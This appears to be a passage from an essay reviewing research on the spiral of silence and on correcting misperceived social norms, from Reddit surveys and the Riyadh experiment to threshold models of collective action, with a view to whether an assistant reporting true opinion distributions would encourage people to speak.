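For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit, a discussion site where people post under pseudonyms. They had a language model propose controversial subjects, such as affirmative action and military spending, and asked community members to confirm that the subjects belonged in that community. Participants chose the side they agreed with and estimated how far most of the community agreed. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed their view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post it from their main account. The analysis covers 439 answers about twelve communities, from only 58 people.

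When participants felt outnumbered, 72.1 per cent of their answers indicated silence, meaning a rating of 4 or lower. About half the answers did so when participants felt they were in the majority. Zhao and colleagues give the share of these majority answers that favoured posting as 47.2 per cent in one place and 52.8 per cent in another. The two figures add up to 100, so one of them is probably the share that indicated silence. Depending on which one it is, feeling outnumbered went with 19 to 25 more silent answers per hundred. The researchers also counted participants as outnumbered if they thought most members were neutral, which is a milder situation than facing a hostile majority.

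Participants' answers depended more on who they were than on whether they felt outnumbered. Everything the researchers measured, including personal characteristics and posting habits, explained about a quarter of the variation in the answers. Accounting for other differences between individuals and between communities raised this to about four fifths.

On Reddit, users can also upvote a comment anonymously to make it more prominent. Participants were likely to upvote 65 per cent of the views they held but thought unpopular, including about half of those they would not post themselves. This fits the idea that people fear being identified with an unpopular view, although upvoting also takes less effort than writing.

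Zhao and colleagues also looked for community features associated with less silence. Participants who felt outnumbered were more willing to post where they thought the members were diverse. They were less willing where moderators removed more posts, although the researchers had expected moderation to reassure them. People may fear that moderators will remove their comments too. But the removal rates came from only twelve communities, so one or two unusual ones could have produced this result. Whether members seemed included and able to contribute made no clear difference.

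This kind of silence could distort what readers see. In r/politics, a large Reddit community, 74 per cent of the links whose political leaning the researchers could identify were liberal, while 59 per cent of the active members they surveyed described themselves as liberal. But a few liberals who post constantly could produce the same imbalance without anyone else feeling silenced. Whatever its cause, the imbalance matters for assistants because they learn about opinion from public text.

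### Does the feeling cause the silence?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between feeling outnumbered and staying silent does not show that one causes the other. A team member's certainty that evening messages are wrong may lead them both to assume that everyone sensible agrees and to complain. Speaking up can also make people feel less outnumbered, because those who complain at lunch hear from colleagues who feel the same way.

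Following the same people over time rules out some of these explanations. *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence* (Matthes, 2015) used three rounds of survey data about unemployment. When people's perception of the opinion climate changed, how much they expressed their views tended to change too, as the theory predicts. A fixed trait such as talkativeness cannot explain this, but growing certainty could, because it might make people both more outspoken and more inclined to think that others agree.

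Thurre and colleagues studied what people had done instead of asking them to imagine conversations. They used surveys that asked 195,194 people in 15 European countries between 2002 and 2016 whether they had signed a petition, displayed a badge or sticker, or joined a demonstration in the past year. Over that period, supporters of immigration became less outspoken relative to its opponents in France, Ireland and Switzerland, and more outspoken in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom. In the other eight countries, allowing for change over time did not clearly improve the analysis.

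This is weak support for the theory. The surveys did not record what respondents thought the majority believed, or what their petitions and demonstrations were about. Thurre and colleagues also had no independent way to tell which side seemed to be winning. They were ready to count a shift in either direction as a spiral of silence, so their test could hardly refute the theory.

Even proof that feeling outnumbered causes silence would not fully establish the second premise of the hopeful case, which is about people who wrongly believe they are outnumbered. Most of these studies measured whether people felt outnumbered but not whether they actually were, so some of the silence they recorded may be conformity to a real majority.

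### Commenters against polls

An experiment gives better evidence about cause because it randomly assigns the opinion climate each participant sees. In *Polls Versus Commenters*, Nekmat (2019) showed university students in Singapore a mock news report about a proposal for an official LGBT student group. The report cited national polls in which 65 to 70 per cent of Singaporeans took one side. Ten people had commented, seven on one side and three on the other. The majority side in the polls and in the comments varied independently, so a student could see polls that agreed with them while most commenters did not. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post their own opinion in the forum and on Facebook.

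Students were clearly more willing to post when most forum commenters shared their view (average rating 3.97) than when most disagreed (2.81). Agreement with the polls had no statistically clear effect overall, though the averages for the four groups show a more complicated pattern.

| Likelihood of posting, from 1 to 7 | In the forum | On Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Polls and commenters both agree with the student | 3.41 | 3.43 |
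| Only the polls agree | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| Only the commenters agree | 4.31 | 4.63 |
| Neither agrees | 2.76 | 2.82 |

Students who had the commenters on their side were, unexpectedly, most eager to post when the polls were against them. Nekmat suggests that they wanted to correct a public impression they disagreed with, and that the friendly comments gave them enough support to try. A favourable poll made almost no difference to students who faced hostile commenters.

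Two labels in Nekmat's paper may be the wrong way round, because the overall averages put posting slightly higher when the polls agreed with the student, whereas the four group averages imply the reverse. Nekmat also left out 37 students whose behaviour did not match their ratings. Of these, 31 had said they were likely to post but did not, and six did the opposite, so in these cases, at least, stated willingness mostly overstated what people did. Excluding people for what they did after seeing the page can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The final sample of 298 students was also too small to rule out a modest effect of polls.

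A statistic that an assistant quotes is much more like the polls than the comments, because it describes people who will mostly never hear what the user says, whereas the commenters were in the discussion. If Nekmat's results carry over, an employee's nine colleagues will influence whether the employee complains about evening messages more than a national figure will.

The experiment does not show why the polls had so little influence. The comments came from a closer group, but they were also more vivid because ten people gave their opinions in words. A percentage for the user's own team might therefore have more influence than a national one, or it might have just as little because it is still only a percentage. The evidence on national opinion is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Gearhart and Zhang, cited by Nekmat, agreement with national opinion encouraged people to speak on social media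 more than agreement with friends and family did.

The results still reasonably support a weak form of the second premise. Seeing disagreement nearby seems to make people less willing to speak, but the average effect is small, and beliefs about national opinion may not be what keeps them quiet.

### Who speaks regardless

Some people speak up even when they feel outnumbered. On two of her twelve subjects, Noelle-Neumann found that minorities of 17 to 25 per cent, who opposed West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw or supported the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She thought a long dispute could reduce a losing side to a "hard core" of people who had become used to isolation and often chose companions and media that agreed with them. Later writers also describe an "avant-garde" who speak up for a view while it is still unpopular.

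Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer (2010), in *A Spiral of Silence for Some*, link being in the hard core to certainty, since people who are sure they are right need less support from others. In the Singapore experiment, however, certainty made no clear difference to whether students posted, but those who cared more about LGBT issues were more likely to do so.

Some people are reluctant to share their opinions in almost any setting. Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan developed a questionnaire to measure this reluctance as a personality trait. Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of viewpoints in universities, describes the trait as a willingness to withhold one's true opinion from an audience that seems to disagree. The Reddit survey included the questionnaire and found no clear link between the trait and posting, but with 58 participants it could easily have missed one.

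People also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with what the majority thinks. Students in Nekmat's experiment who feared breaking the law online were considerably less willing to post, regardless of the opinions shown in polls and comments. An assistant could truthfully tell them that most people share their view, but that would not reduce the legal penalty for expressing it.

A small hard core can supply most of the voices. If 20 people in a hundred always speak and only a fifth of the other 80 do, the minority supplies 20 voices and the majority 16. Telling people the majority's true size would do little to quiet the 20. It could encourage some of the 64 silent people to speak, if they are silent because they feel outnumbered and not because they are indifferent or afraid of punishment. Researchers test this more directly in experiments where they tell people the true figure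 and then observe who speaks.

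## What happens when people are told the true distribution

The third premise of the hopeful case is that more people speak once they learn the true distribution. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports one of the clearest experiments on correcting a perception gap, conducted in a Riyadh hotel in October 2017. It studied Saudi men's views on women working outside the home, although it observed what people did, not what they said. Saudi husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives take a job, so a man who privately approves may still refuse if he thinks his neighbours would look down on him. In this experiment and others like it, people got the true figures from researchers, not from an AI assistant.

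### Husbands in Riyadh

The 500 participants were married men aged 18 to 35 with at least some college education. They came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be free to work outside the home. The researchers offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess at how many others in the room agreed. The average guess was 63 per cent, 24 percentage points too low, even though the average man knew 15 of the other 29 men in his group.

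A random half of the men then saw, on their own phones, a chart of the actual answers given in the room. All the men chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| | Did not see the chart | Saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
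| Later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Later: wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Later: wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Later: average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The differences in sign-ups, applications and interviews are unlikely to be due to chance, although only 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other had interviews. The difference in employment, 14 wives against 18, could easily be due to chance. The husbands also reported the later figures, and those who had seen the chart may have been more willing to say their wives were looking for work. Some of the applications may have come from the job service, so they do not show that the corrected belief was still influencing decisions months later.

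The belief lasted, though. In the phone call, the men who had seen the chart gave clearly higher estimates of how many residents of their neighbourhood would agree. They had applied what they learned about the group in the hotel room to their wider neighbourhood.

If the chart worked by correcting underestimates, it should have changed the behaviour only of men who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent among men whose guesses had been too low or exactly right, and fell from 31 to 28 per cent among those who had guessed too high. This is the expected pattern, but the difference between the two groups' responses could be due to chance. Larger corrections also went with more sign-ups, about 7 more per hundred men for each standard deviation.

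Little of the chart's effect is likely to have come from persuading men that women ought to work, because 87 per cent already thought so, and the effect was the same when the researchers excluded the rest.

Social desirability bias could still have inflated the 87 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for it with a list experiment in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and only some of the lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count were 2.0 without the statement and 2.8 with it, about 80 per cent of respondents would agree with it. This method put support at 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

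In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women looking for work a one-day job, which they could do by phone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. The company told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. About 33 per cent of the women told this chose the mall and about 26 per cent turned up to work there, compared with 18 per cent and 15 per cent of the others.

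The misperception was very small among Saudi men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and very large among those who rarely did. Ordinary conversation may therefore show men what others believe, as the chart does, although men who already know that others agree may find the subject easier to raise.

A correction also covers only the question that people answered. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment, but the pattern differed markedly for questions about its effect on the family. A husband might learn that his neighbours would let women work and still misjudge how they think it affects children.

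### Climate opinion in eleven countries

A similar correction had almost no effect in a much broader experiment. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and India. In each country, between 71 and 88 per cent of people believed human activity was partly or mainly responsible for climate change, and participants underestimated these shares by 8 to 21 percentage points. The researchers reminded all participants of the estimates they had given, then showed half of them the real figure from a YouGov poll.

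Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to express their opinion on climate change among fellow citizens they did not know. Being told the true figure raised willingness by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the uninformed group to a position higher than about 52 per cent of it. The 90 per cent credible interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, meaning that the true effect has a 90 per cent probability of lying in that range, given the data and the statistical model. The range includes no effect and a slight fall.

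Geiger and colleagues call this moderate evidence that willingness rose. Their calculation appears to weigh the possibility of a rise against that of a fall, whereas for several other outcomes they weighed an effect against no effect. On those outcomes, the evidence clearly favoured no effect. The figure did not make people more prepared to change how they lived, more supportive of government action or more confident that their compatriots could prevent the worst consequences.

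One possible explanation is that participants did not believe the figure. A follow-up in Brazil, with 219 participants, suggests that they partly believed it. Among people who accepted human-caused climate change, those who had seen the true figure of 88 per cent later estimated 73 per cent on average, compared with 64 per cent among those who had not, so seeing the figure closed less than half of the gap.

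Most participants also had little reason to feel outnumbered. The average guess was between 62 and 74 per cent in every country, so people typically knew that most others believed in human-caused climate change and only underestimated the size of the majority. They were also fairly willing to speak, at about 5.4 out of 7. But the men in Riyadh guessed 63 per cent on average and the correction still affected them, so knowing who is in the majority cannot be the whole explanation.

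The more important difference may be how closely the figure related to the decision people then made. In Riyadh, the men learned whether others accepted women working and then decided whether to help their own wives find work. In the climate experiment, people learned what others believed about the causes of a problem and then said what they would do about it. Knowing that most of their compatriots blame human activity gives people little idea whether those compatriots would approve of someone giving up a car. Geiger and colleagues also cite a trial in 63 countries in which a message about public consensus on climate change had no effect on other climate outcomes.

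They add that many earlier environmental experiments used invented figures, which may have been more encouraging than those from any real poll. Those experiments can show how people respond when told that a strong majority holds a view, but they probably overstate the effect of telling people the true figures.

The analysis left out people who doubt human-caused climate change because there were too few of them. So it cannot show whether learning the true figure would make people in a real minority quieter, as the spiral of silence theory predicts.

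### Learning that others would speak

People in the climate experiment only imagined speaking, but Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, asked Americans for permission to publish their opinions. In 2021 and 2023, a total of 3,152 participants said how far they agreed with one or both of two statements: that trans women should be able to compete in women's sports, and that many people are too sensitive about race. The researchers then asked whether they could post the answer with the participant's name on a public Twitter page. They expected the recruitment company to refuse to release the names, but told participants this only at the end. In the waves where participants were asked how likely publication was, only 13 per cent had thought it extremely unlikely.

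Participants gave permission to publish only 24 per cent of their answers. Conservative answers were more common than liberal ones, but the people who gave them were less willing to be named, while about 40 per cent of those with the most strongly liberal views agreed. Readers of the page would therefore have seen a more liberal public than the survey found. People also seem to have changed the views they stated, as well as withholding them. In 2021, participants who knew while answering that their opinions might be published gave answers about 5 points further to the left on a 100-point scale, although this was statistically clear only after adjusting for differences between participants.

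In the 2023 experiment, 1,502 participants learned what percentage of an earlier group had agreed to publish their views under their own names. A random half saw a high figure, 60 or 67 per cent depending on the subject, while the others saw 13 or 7 per cent. All four figures were true, because Morales and Samahita took them from earlier participants in states where willingness happened to be very high or very low. Participants who saw the high figures were about 5 percentage points more willing to publish.

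The low figures may have caused part of this difference by discouraging people. In a further round of the experiment, some participants saw no figure. Willingness was 4.5 points higher among those who saw the high figures than in this group, but that difference could be due to chance.

More importantly, the participants learned how many others would speak, but not what they thought. The high figures did not noticeably change their estimates of what participants in general believed. In the team of ten, this would be like hearing "six of your colleagues would say openly what they think of the evening rule" rather than "seven of your colleagues dislike it". The first statement could encourage both supporters and opponents of the rule to speak, because it suggests that speaking is normal. The third premise is about the second kind of statement, so the experiment supports it only indirectly.

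Even learning that others will speak up can make people less likely to do so themselves. Morales and Samahita cite research on political participation in which people did less when they expected others to act, presumably because someone else would bear the burden. A team member who hears that six colleagues are ready to complain may leave the complaining to them.

Fear of punishment may also cancel the encouragement. About two thirds of the 2023 participants had first read a warning about people who lost their jobs over social media posts. The high figures raised willingness to publish by 9 points among participants who had not read the warning. The increase was about 3.5 points among those who had, and could have been due to chance. The difference between these two effects was also uncertain, so the evidence that fear limits the encouragement is only suggestive.

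### Beliefs move more easily than behaviour

The larger collection of studies reviewed by Bursztyn and Yang shows the same weak link between belief and behaviour. Attempts to correct a misperception moved people's beliefs in the intended direction in all but one study. In about 40 per cent of the studies where beliefs could be compared with the truth, the average belief moved at least halfway towards it, and it never overshot.

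To compare effects on behaviour, they use a measure called the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = 100 × (y₁ − y₀) / (e₁ − e₀) × 1 / (1 − b).

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of the informed and uninformed groups who act, e₁ and e₀ are the shares of each group who receive the information, and b is the share who would act without it. In Riyadh, everyone in one group saw the chart and nobody in the other did, so e₁ − e₀ is 1. The rate for sign-ups is 100 × (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11. This means that of every 100 men who would otherwise have taken the gift card, about 11 signed up because they saw the chart.

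Persuasion rates across the studies ranged from 0 to about 50 per cent. About a third were above 10 per cent, and most of those were for behaviour measured immediately after people received the information. A study of attitudes to immigrants found a rate of 23 per cent when measured immediately, while a study of Italian voters found 0.4 per cent after more than a week. The later job applications in Riyadh are an exception, with a rate of about 11 per cent.

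Few researchers measured the same people's behaviour both immediately and much later, so the pattern does not prove that effects fade. The studies that measured behaviour after a delay were more often about politics, where behaviour may be harder to change regardless of the delay. If effects do fade, people may be forgetting the number or returning to their earlier guess. Bursztyn and Yang suggest that some people replace one misperception with another. Someone who learns that immigrants commit less crime than they thought may start to worry about jobs instead.

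Stories and direct experience may change beliefs more than statistics do. Three of the five largest changes in belief came from the few studies that used anecdotes, training or personal contact instead of figures. These studies differed from the rest in many other ways, but the pattern fits the Singapore experiment, where ten written comments had more influence than a national poll.

Public health campaigns have tested norm messages on a larger scale. One British campaign encouraged people to book a health check by telling them that six million others had already had one. In 2025, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues published an analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that combined 89 studies of such messages in developed countries, including unpublished work. They found no statistically significant effect on health behaviour, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns*.

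The near-zero average effect across the 89 studies is a serious reason to doubt that a sentence about other people will change what someone does. It is weaker evidence against correcting pluralistic ignorance, because only ten of the studies measured whether people had misjudged the norm, and a message can't correct a mistake its readers haven't made. Many people also skip health checks for reasons unrelated to other people, such as a lack of time. And the average effect can be near zero when a message moves some people one way and others the opposite way.

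### The boomerang effect

A message about what is typical reaches people both above and below the norm. Telling students that most of their peers have four drinks or fewer at a party may restrain the heaviest drinkers, but it also tells nondrinkers that they are unusual. *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?*, a plan for a systematic review, calls it a "boomerang effect" when such messages lead people who already behave well to behave worse.

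Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested this with the electricity use of 290 households in San Marcos, California. Research assistants read the meters and hung messages on the doors. Every message gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. For a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a happy face if use was below average and a sad face if it was above. The face added an injunctive norm (approval or disapproval) to the descriptive norm (the neighbourhood average).

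| Average daily use in kilowatt-hours | Before | About a week after the first message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High users, average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Low users, average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| High users, average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Low users, average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Among the households that saw only the average, the 64 high users cut their consumption and the 79 low users increased theirs, both moving towards the average. These changes almost cancelled out, leaving a net saving of about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per household per day. An analyst looking only at the overall average would have concluded that the message did nothing. Among the households that also saw the faces, the net saving was about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, because the low users increased their consumption by much less.

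But every household was told the average, so the experiment had no untreated group. A household that used unusually little electricity in one fortnight, perhaps because the family was away, would tend to use more in the next even if it had not been told the average. This return to normal could explain some of the rise among low users and some of the fall among high users.

Drift cannot explain the difference between low users who received a happy face and those who did not, since both groups would have drifted equally. The difference was 0.65 kilowatt-hours in the first week, and the test statistics Schultz and colleagues report imply a roughly 15 per cent probability of a difference at least this large by chance. Over the following three weeks the difference grew to 0.88 kilowatt-hours, and the probability fell to about 4 per cent. The remedy therefore has some support, but from a small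 experiment. *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions* cites several other studies in which combining the two kinds of norm had the strongest effects.

The company Opower later sent similar comparisons, with a sign of approval, to more than 60 million households. In a 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues report average savings of 2 to 5 per cent across more than a hundred programmes. At first, these programmes compared recipients with randomly selected households that received nothing. In one large trial, the saving halved when the reports stopped. Repeated corrections may therefore work where a single one does not, although using electricity at home is very different from voicing an opinion.

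Telling people the true distribution of opinion can also boomerang. In the team of ten, an accurate count would encourage the seven opponents of the evening rule but might quieten the three supporters, who would learn that they are outnumbered. In Riyadh, sign-ups fell slightly among men who had overestimated support, which is consistent with such an effect, but the fall was well within the range of chance.

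The happy face is hard to adapt to reports of opinion. The energy researchers wanted everyone to use less, but someone reporting a distribution of opinion has no obvious reason to approve of one side. As a neutral equivalent, they might add, if it is true, that most of the team want colleagues to say what they think. None of these experiments tested such a message.

### When a correction is likely to work

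A correction can have much effect only if people were substantially wrong. The Riyadh results support this, since larger corrections went with more sign-ups. But a large misperception is not enough, because the climate figure had little effect even in Brazil, where people underestimated the majority by 21 points. An accurate figure can reassure people only if their view is more common than they thought. Hearing that just 40 per cent of a group hold a view may not encourage anyone, although Schultz and colleagues cite early evidence that a small share can be motivating when it is growing quickly. That evidence fits Noelle-Neumann's argument that people pay attention to how opinion is changing as well as to what most people currently think.

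The figure should also describe people whose opinion matters to the listener. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tested signs asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. Signs saying that most guests did so worked better than signs appealing to guests to protect the environment, and they worked best when they described guests in the setting closest to the reader's own. A figure about the wrong group can even provoke resistance. In a reanalysis of Opower's data, politically conservative households that used a lot of electricity and showed no sign of environmental commitment increased their use after receiving the comparison, perhaps because they did not want to resemble the people it described.

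Still, the reference group doesn't have to be small or local. The Saudi women responded to a national figure about men they had mostly never met, possibly because they took it as a sign of how acceptable their work would be in public. But in the climate experiment, a national figure barely affected participants, even though most identified strongly with their country. There is reasonably good evidence that figures have more effect when they describe a relevant group, but nobody can yet use it to predict which group people will find relevant.

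There is much less direct evidence about the role of trust in the source, although that trust is essential if the figure comes from an assistant. The men in Riyadh knew where the numbers came from because they had just answered the same question in the same room as the people in the chart. Neither that experiment nor the climate and publication experiments varied who supplied the figure. People who move only part of the way towards the truth, as the Brazilians did, may distrust the source or may be combining the new figure with their earlier expectation. These results therefore cannot show how much users would trust the same figure from an assistant.

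Finally, the action has to demand little enough of people for a change in belief to change their decision. Signing up for the job service cost the men in Riyadh a $5 gift card, and the effect on employment months later was too small to distinguish from chance. As in the donation experiments by Tiede and colleagues, the less demanding response changed more clearly. These comparisons suggest that how much an action demands matters, but the actions also differed in other ways, and the one experiment that deliberately made speaking seem more dangerous gave an uncertain result. An employee who learns that seven of ten colleagues dislike evening messages might readily complain about them over lunch but still keep quiet in front of the manager who decides on promotions.

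## Why telling each person privately may not be enough

An employee who learns that most of her colleagues dislike a rule still has to guess what they will do about it. If she thinks they are as mistaken as she was until today, she will expect them to keep quiet and may keep quiet too. Her second-order belief, about what her colleagues think, is now correct, but her third-order belief, about what they think other people think, is wrong.

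### A workplace of 100

Suppose that 70 people in a company of 100 oppose a rule. Each of them will object only if they expect at least 40 others to object too, perhaps because the manager could punish a handful of complainers but not 41. The other 30 people support the rule and never object. Everyone believes that only 34 people oppose the rule and assumes that their colleagues believe this too. An assistant with access to an anonymous staff survey then tells each of the 70, including Ana and Ben, in a private chat that 70 per cent of the staff oppose the rule.

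1. Ana now knows that 69 other people oppose the rule, which is well above the 40 she needs.
2. She does not know that the assistant told anyone else. As far as she knows, Ben still believes that only 34 people oppose it.
3. Someone who believes this cannot expect 40 others to object, so Ana expects Ben to stay silent.
4. She expects the same of the other 68 opponents, so she says nothing.
5. The others reason as Ana does. Nobody objects, although all 70 know that the rule is unpopular.

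A second private message would not solve the problem. Suppose the assistant also tells each opponent that the others have seen the survey result. Ana now knows that Ben has the right figure, but she doesn't know that Ben received the second message. So she imagines him reasoning as she did in steps 2 to 4, and again expects him to stay silent. A third message, confirming that the others received the second, would leave the same problem because Ana wouldn't know that Ben had received the third.

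If the director reads out the survey at a staff meeting, the figure becomes common knowledge: Ana sees Ben hear it, Ben sees that she has seen this, and so on. Each opponent can then reasonably expect the other 69 to object, and if they all expect this, they all object. The announcement makes a joint objection possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone expects the others to stay quiet even after the meeting, each still expects fewer than 40 to object, and the silence could continue. A show of hands straight afterwards would probably help, because people could expect one another to act at that moment.

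### When some people need little company

People differ in how much of a group must act before they will join in. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this share a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square, one of whom will riot alone, one who will join a single rioter, one who will join two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who would join one rioter needed two instead, the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

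If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

When 60 per cent have joined, for instance, the next round includes everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because nobody new is willing to join.

The workplace example changes if some opponents are bolder. Suppose ten will object even if no one else does, once they know that most colleagues agree with them, and the rest wait until they see enough others object.

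| Number of opponents | Others they must see object first | Total objecting once they join |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 |
| 25 | 40 | 70 |

Private chats are now enough, as long as the first ten people object in front of their colleagues. But if one of the ten is on leave, only nine object and nobody joins them, because the next 15 need to see ten objectors first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such cascades less fragile. Here, if one of those 15 objected on impulse, that would make ten, and others would join until 69 had objected.

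In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) explains where thresholds come from. People gain standing by publicly taking a popular side, but suffer psychologically when they misrepresent what they think. Someone who detests the rule suffers more from pretending to like it, and so needs less company before objecting. In Kuran's model, people respond to the public opposition they expect, so privately telling them how many others secretly oppose the rule won't change what they do unless it also changes that expectation.

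Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed observers. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Kuran's later article *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. These cases fit the theory, but so would almost any sudden collapse, because nobody could observe people's thresholds beforehand.

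### A soap opera in Oaxaca

The best-known field test comparing private with public information took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican community of about 2,500 people. In 2013, Arias worked with UNESCO to produce a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent (*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, 2019). Listeners heard that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong, instead of hearing directly that it is wrong. An assistant might make the same kind of claim about what a majority believes, although this one was a line in a drama, not a poll result.

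The village loudspeaker broadcast the programme once, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the community. Arias invited a random set of households within the loudspeaker's reach to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall. A random set of households outside its reach received the programme on a CD to play at home. The staff who delivered the CDs hinted to each household that it might be the only one to get a copy. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The table compares each group with people outside the loudspeaker's reach who received no CD, after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall.

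| Difference from people who received nothing | CD at home | Loudspeaker only | Loudspeaker and invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem (standard deviations) | −0.14 | +0.43 | +0.63 |
| Would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife (percentage points) | −4 | +10 | +14 |
| Signed a petition for a women's support group (percentage points) | −3 | +1 | +16 |
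| Optimism that the next generation of men will be less abusive (standard deviations) | +0.17 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

The CD had no detectable effect, while the public broadcast changed what people thought their neighbours believed. Arias concludes that the programme worked by showing people what others had heard rather than by persuading them individually. Optimism fell unexpectedly, and Arias suggests that listeners may have realised how common the violence was, or expected men to retaliate as more women spoke out.

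The most important comparison is also the least secure, because terrain rather than random assignment determined who could hear the loudspeaker. The two areas had similar households, and the results were much the same among people living within 300 metres of the town hall, but the areas may have differed in ways Arias did not measure. The people who received a CD were randomly chosen, but only 59 of them answered the survey. On an index combining all the outcomes, they scored 0.12 standard deviations below people who received nothing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.47 to +0.23. This range includes a benefit as large as the loudspeaker's estimated 0.19.

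Signing the petition was the only action Arias recorded. The loudspeaker alone barely affected it, but the invitation seems to have increased signatures. In *How Media Influence Social Norms*, Kumar concludes in a summary for researchers that meeting face to face added nothing to the broadcast, but the gap of about 15 points in petition signatures is unlikely to be due to chance. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so the invitation may have worked partly by telling people that others would be listening, or the meeting may have started conversations afterwards.

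### Telling people that their neighbours know

A larger experiment in Kyrgyzstan randomly varied what participants knew. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues interviewed 5,201 women in 150 villages about whether women should take a greater part in local politics. Ninety-two per cent of a representative sample thought they should. On average, respondents guessed that about 70 per cent of women agreed (a second-order belief) and that their neighbours would put the figure at just over 60 per cent (a third-order belief), which was even further below the actual level of support.

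In *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave each woman one of two expert estimates, either that seven in ten people wanted women to be more politically active or that only one in ten did. They also told a random half of the women that many of their neighbours had heard the same estimate. A few days later, they recorded who came to a village meeting about community grants.

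Without the added remark about neighbours, the estimates changed women's beliefs by a few percentage points but had no clear effect on attendance. With the remark, the gap in attendance between women who heard the high estimate and those who heard the low one widened by 3 percentage points in the expected direction. A change at least this large would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

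This result offers little support for the workplace example, because shared knowledge strengthened only the discouraging message. Among women who heard that only one in ten people supported them, learning that their neighbours had heard it too cut attendance by 3.6 percentage points, from about 19 per cent. Among those who heard that seven in ten did, it had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. The high estimate was closer to what the women already believed, so it had less to correct. But even women who should have concluded that their neighbours had become more supportive were no more likely to attend.

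Esenaliev and colleagues think fear of punishment explains the asymmetry. A neighbour may be more willing to punish someone for breaking a norm if she thinks everyone else knows about the norm too. They later asked 3,760 women about imaginary cases, and the answers fitted this idea, although fewer than one in a hundred said they would punish a woman for attending.

If the risk of punishment keeps people quiet, they may speak more freely when a norm seems unsettled, even if few others agree with them. *Political Participation Under Uncertain Norms* (Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with supporters of both sides of the Brexit dispute. Participants learned how appropriate others thought a second referendum would be, and how sure they were. Learning that others were unsure made participants more willing to donate to campaigns and tweet for them, and had a larger effect than learning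 how many agreed.

### Strict and permissive cultures

The fear of breaking a norm also varies between societies, and the model by Gavrilets and colleagues makes this variation explicit. A "tight" culture has strict norms and punishes people who depart from them, while a "loose" one tolerates departures. After each round of speaking or staying silent (x), everyone sees x̄, the average position of those who spoke, and revises both their private attitude (y) and their belief about the group's attitude (ỹ):

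new y = y + α₁(x − y) + β₁|x̄|(x̄ − y) + γ₁b

new ỹ = ỹ + α₂(y − ỹ) + β₂(x̄ − ỹ) + γ₂b.

In the first equation, people's attitudes move towards what they themselves did (α₁) and towards what others did (β₁). In the second, people assume that others think more or less as they do (α₂) and learn from what others express (β₂). The last terms reflect the material benefit b.

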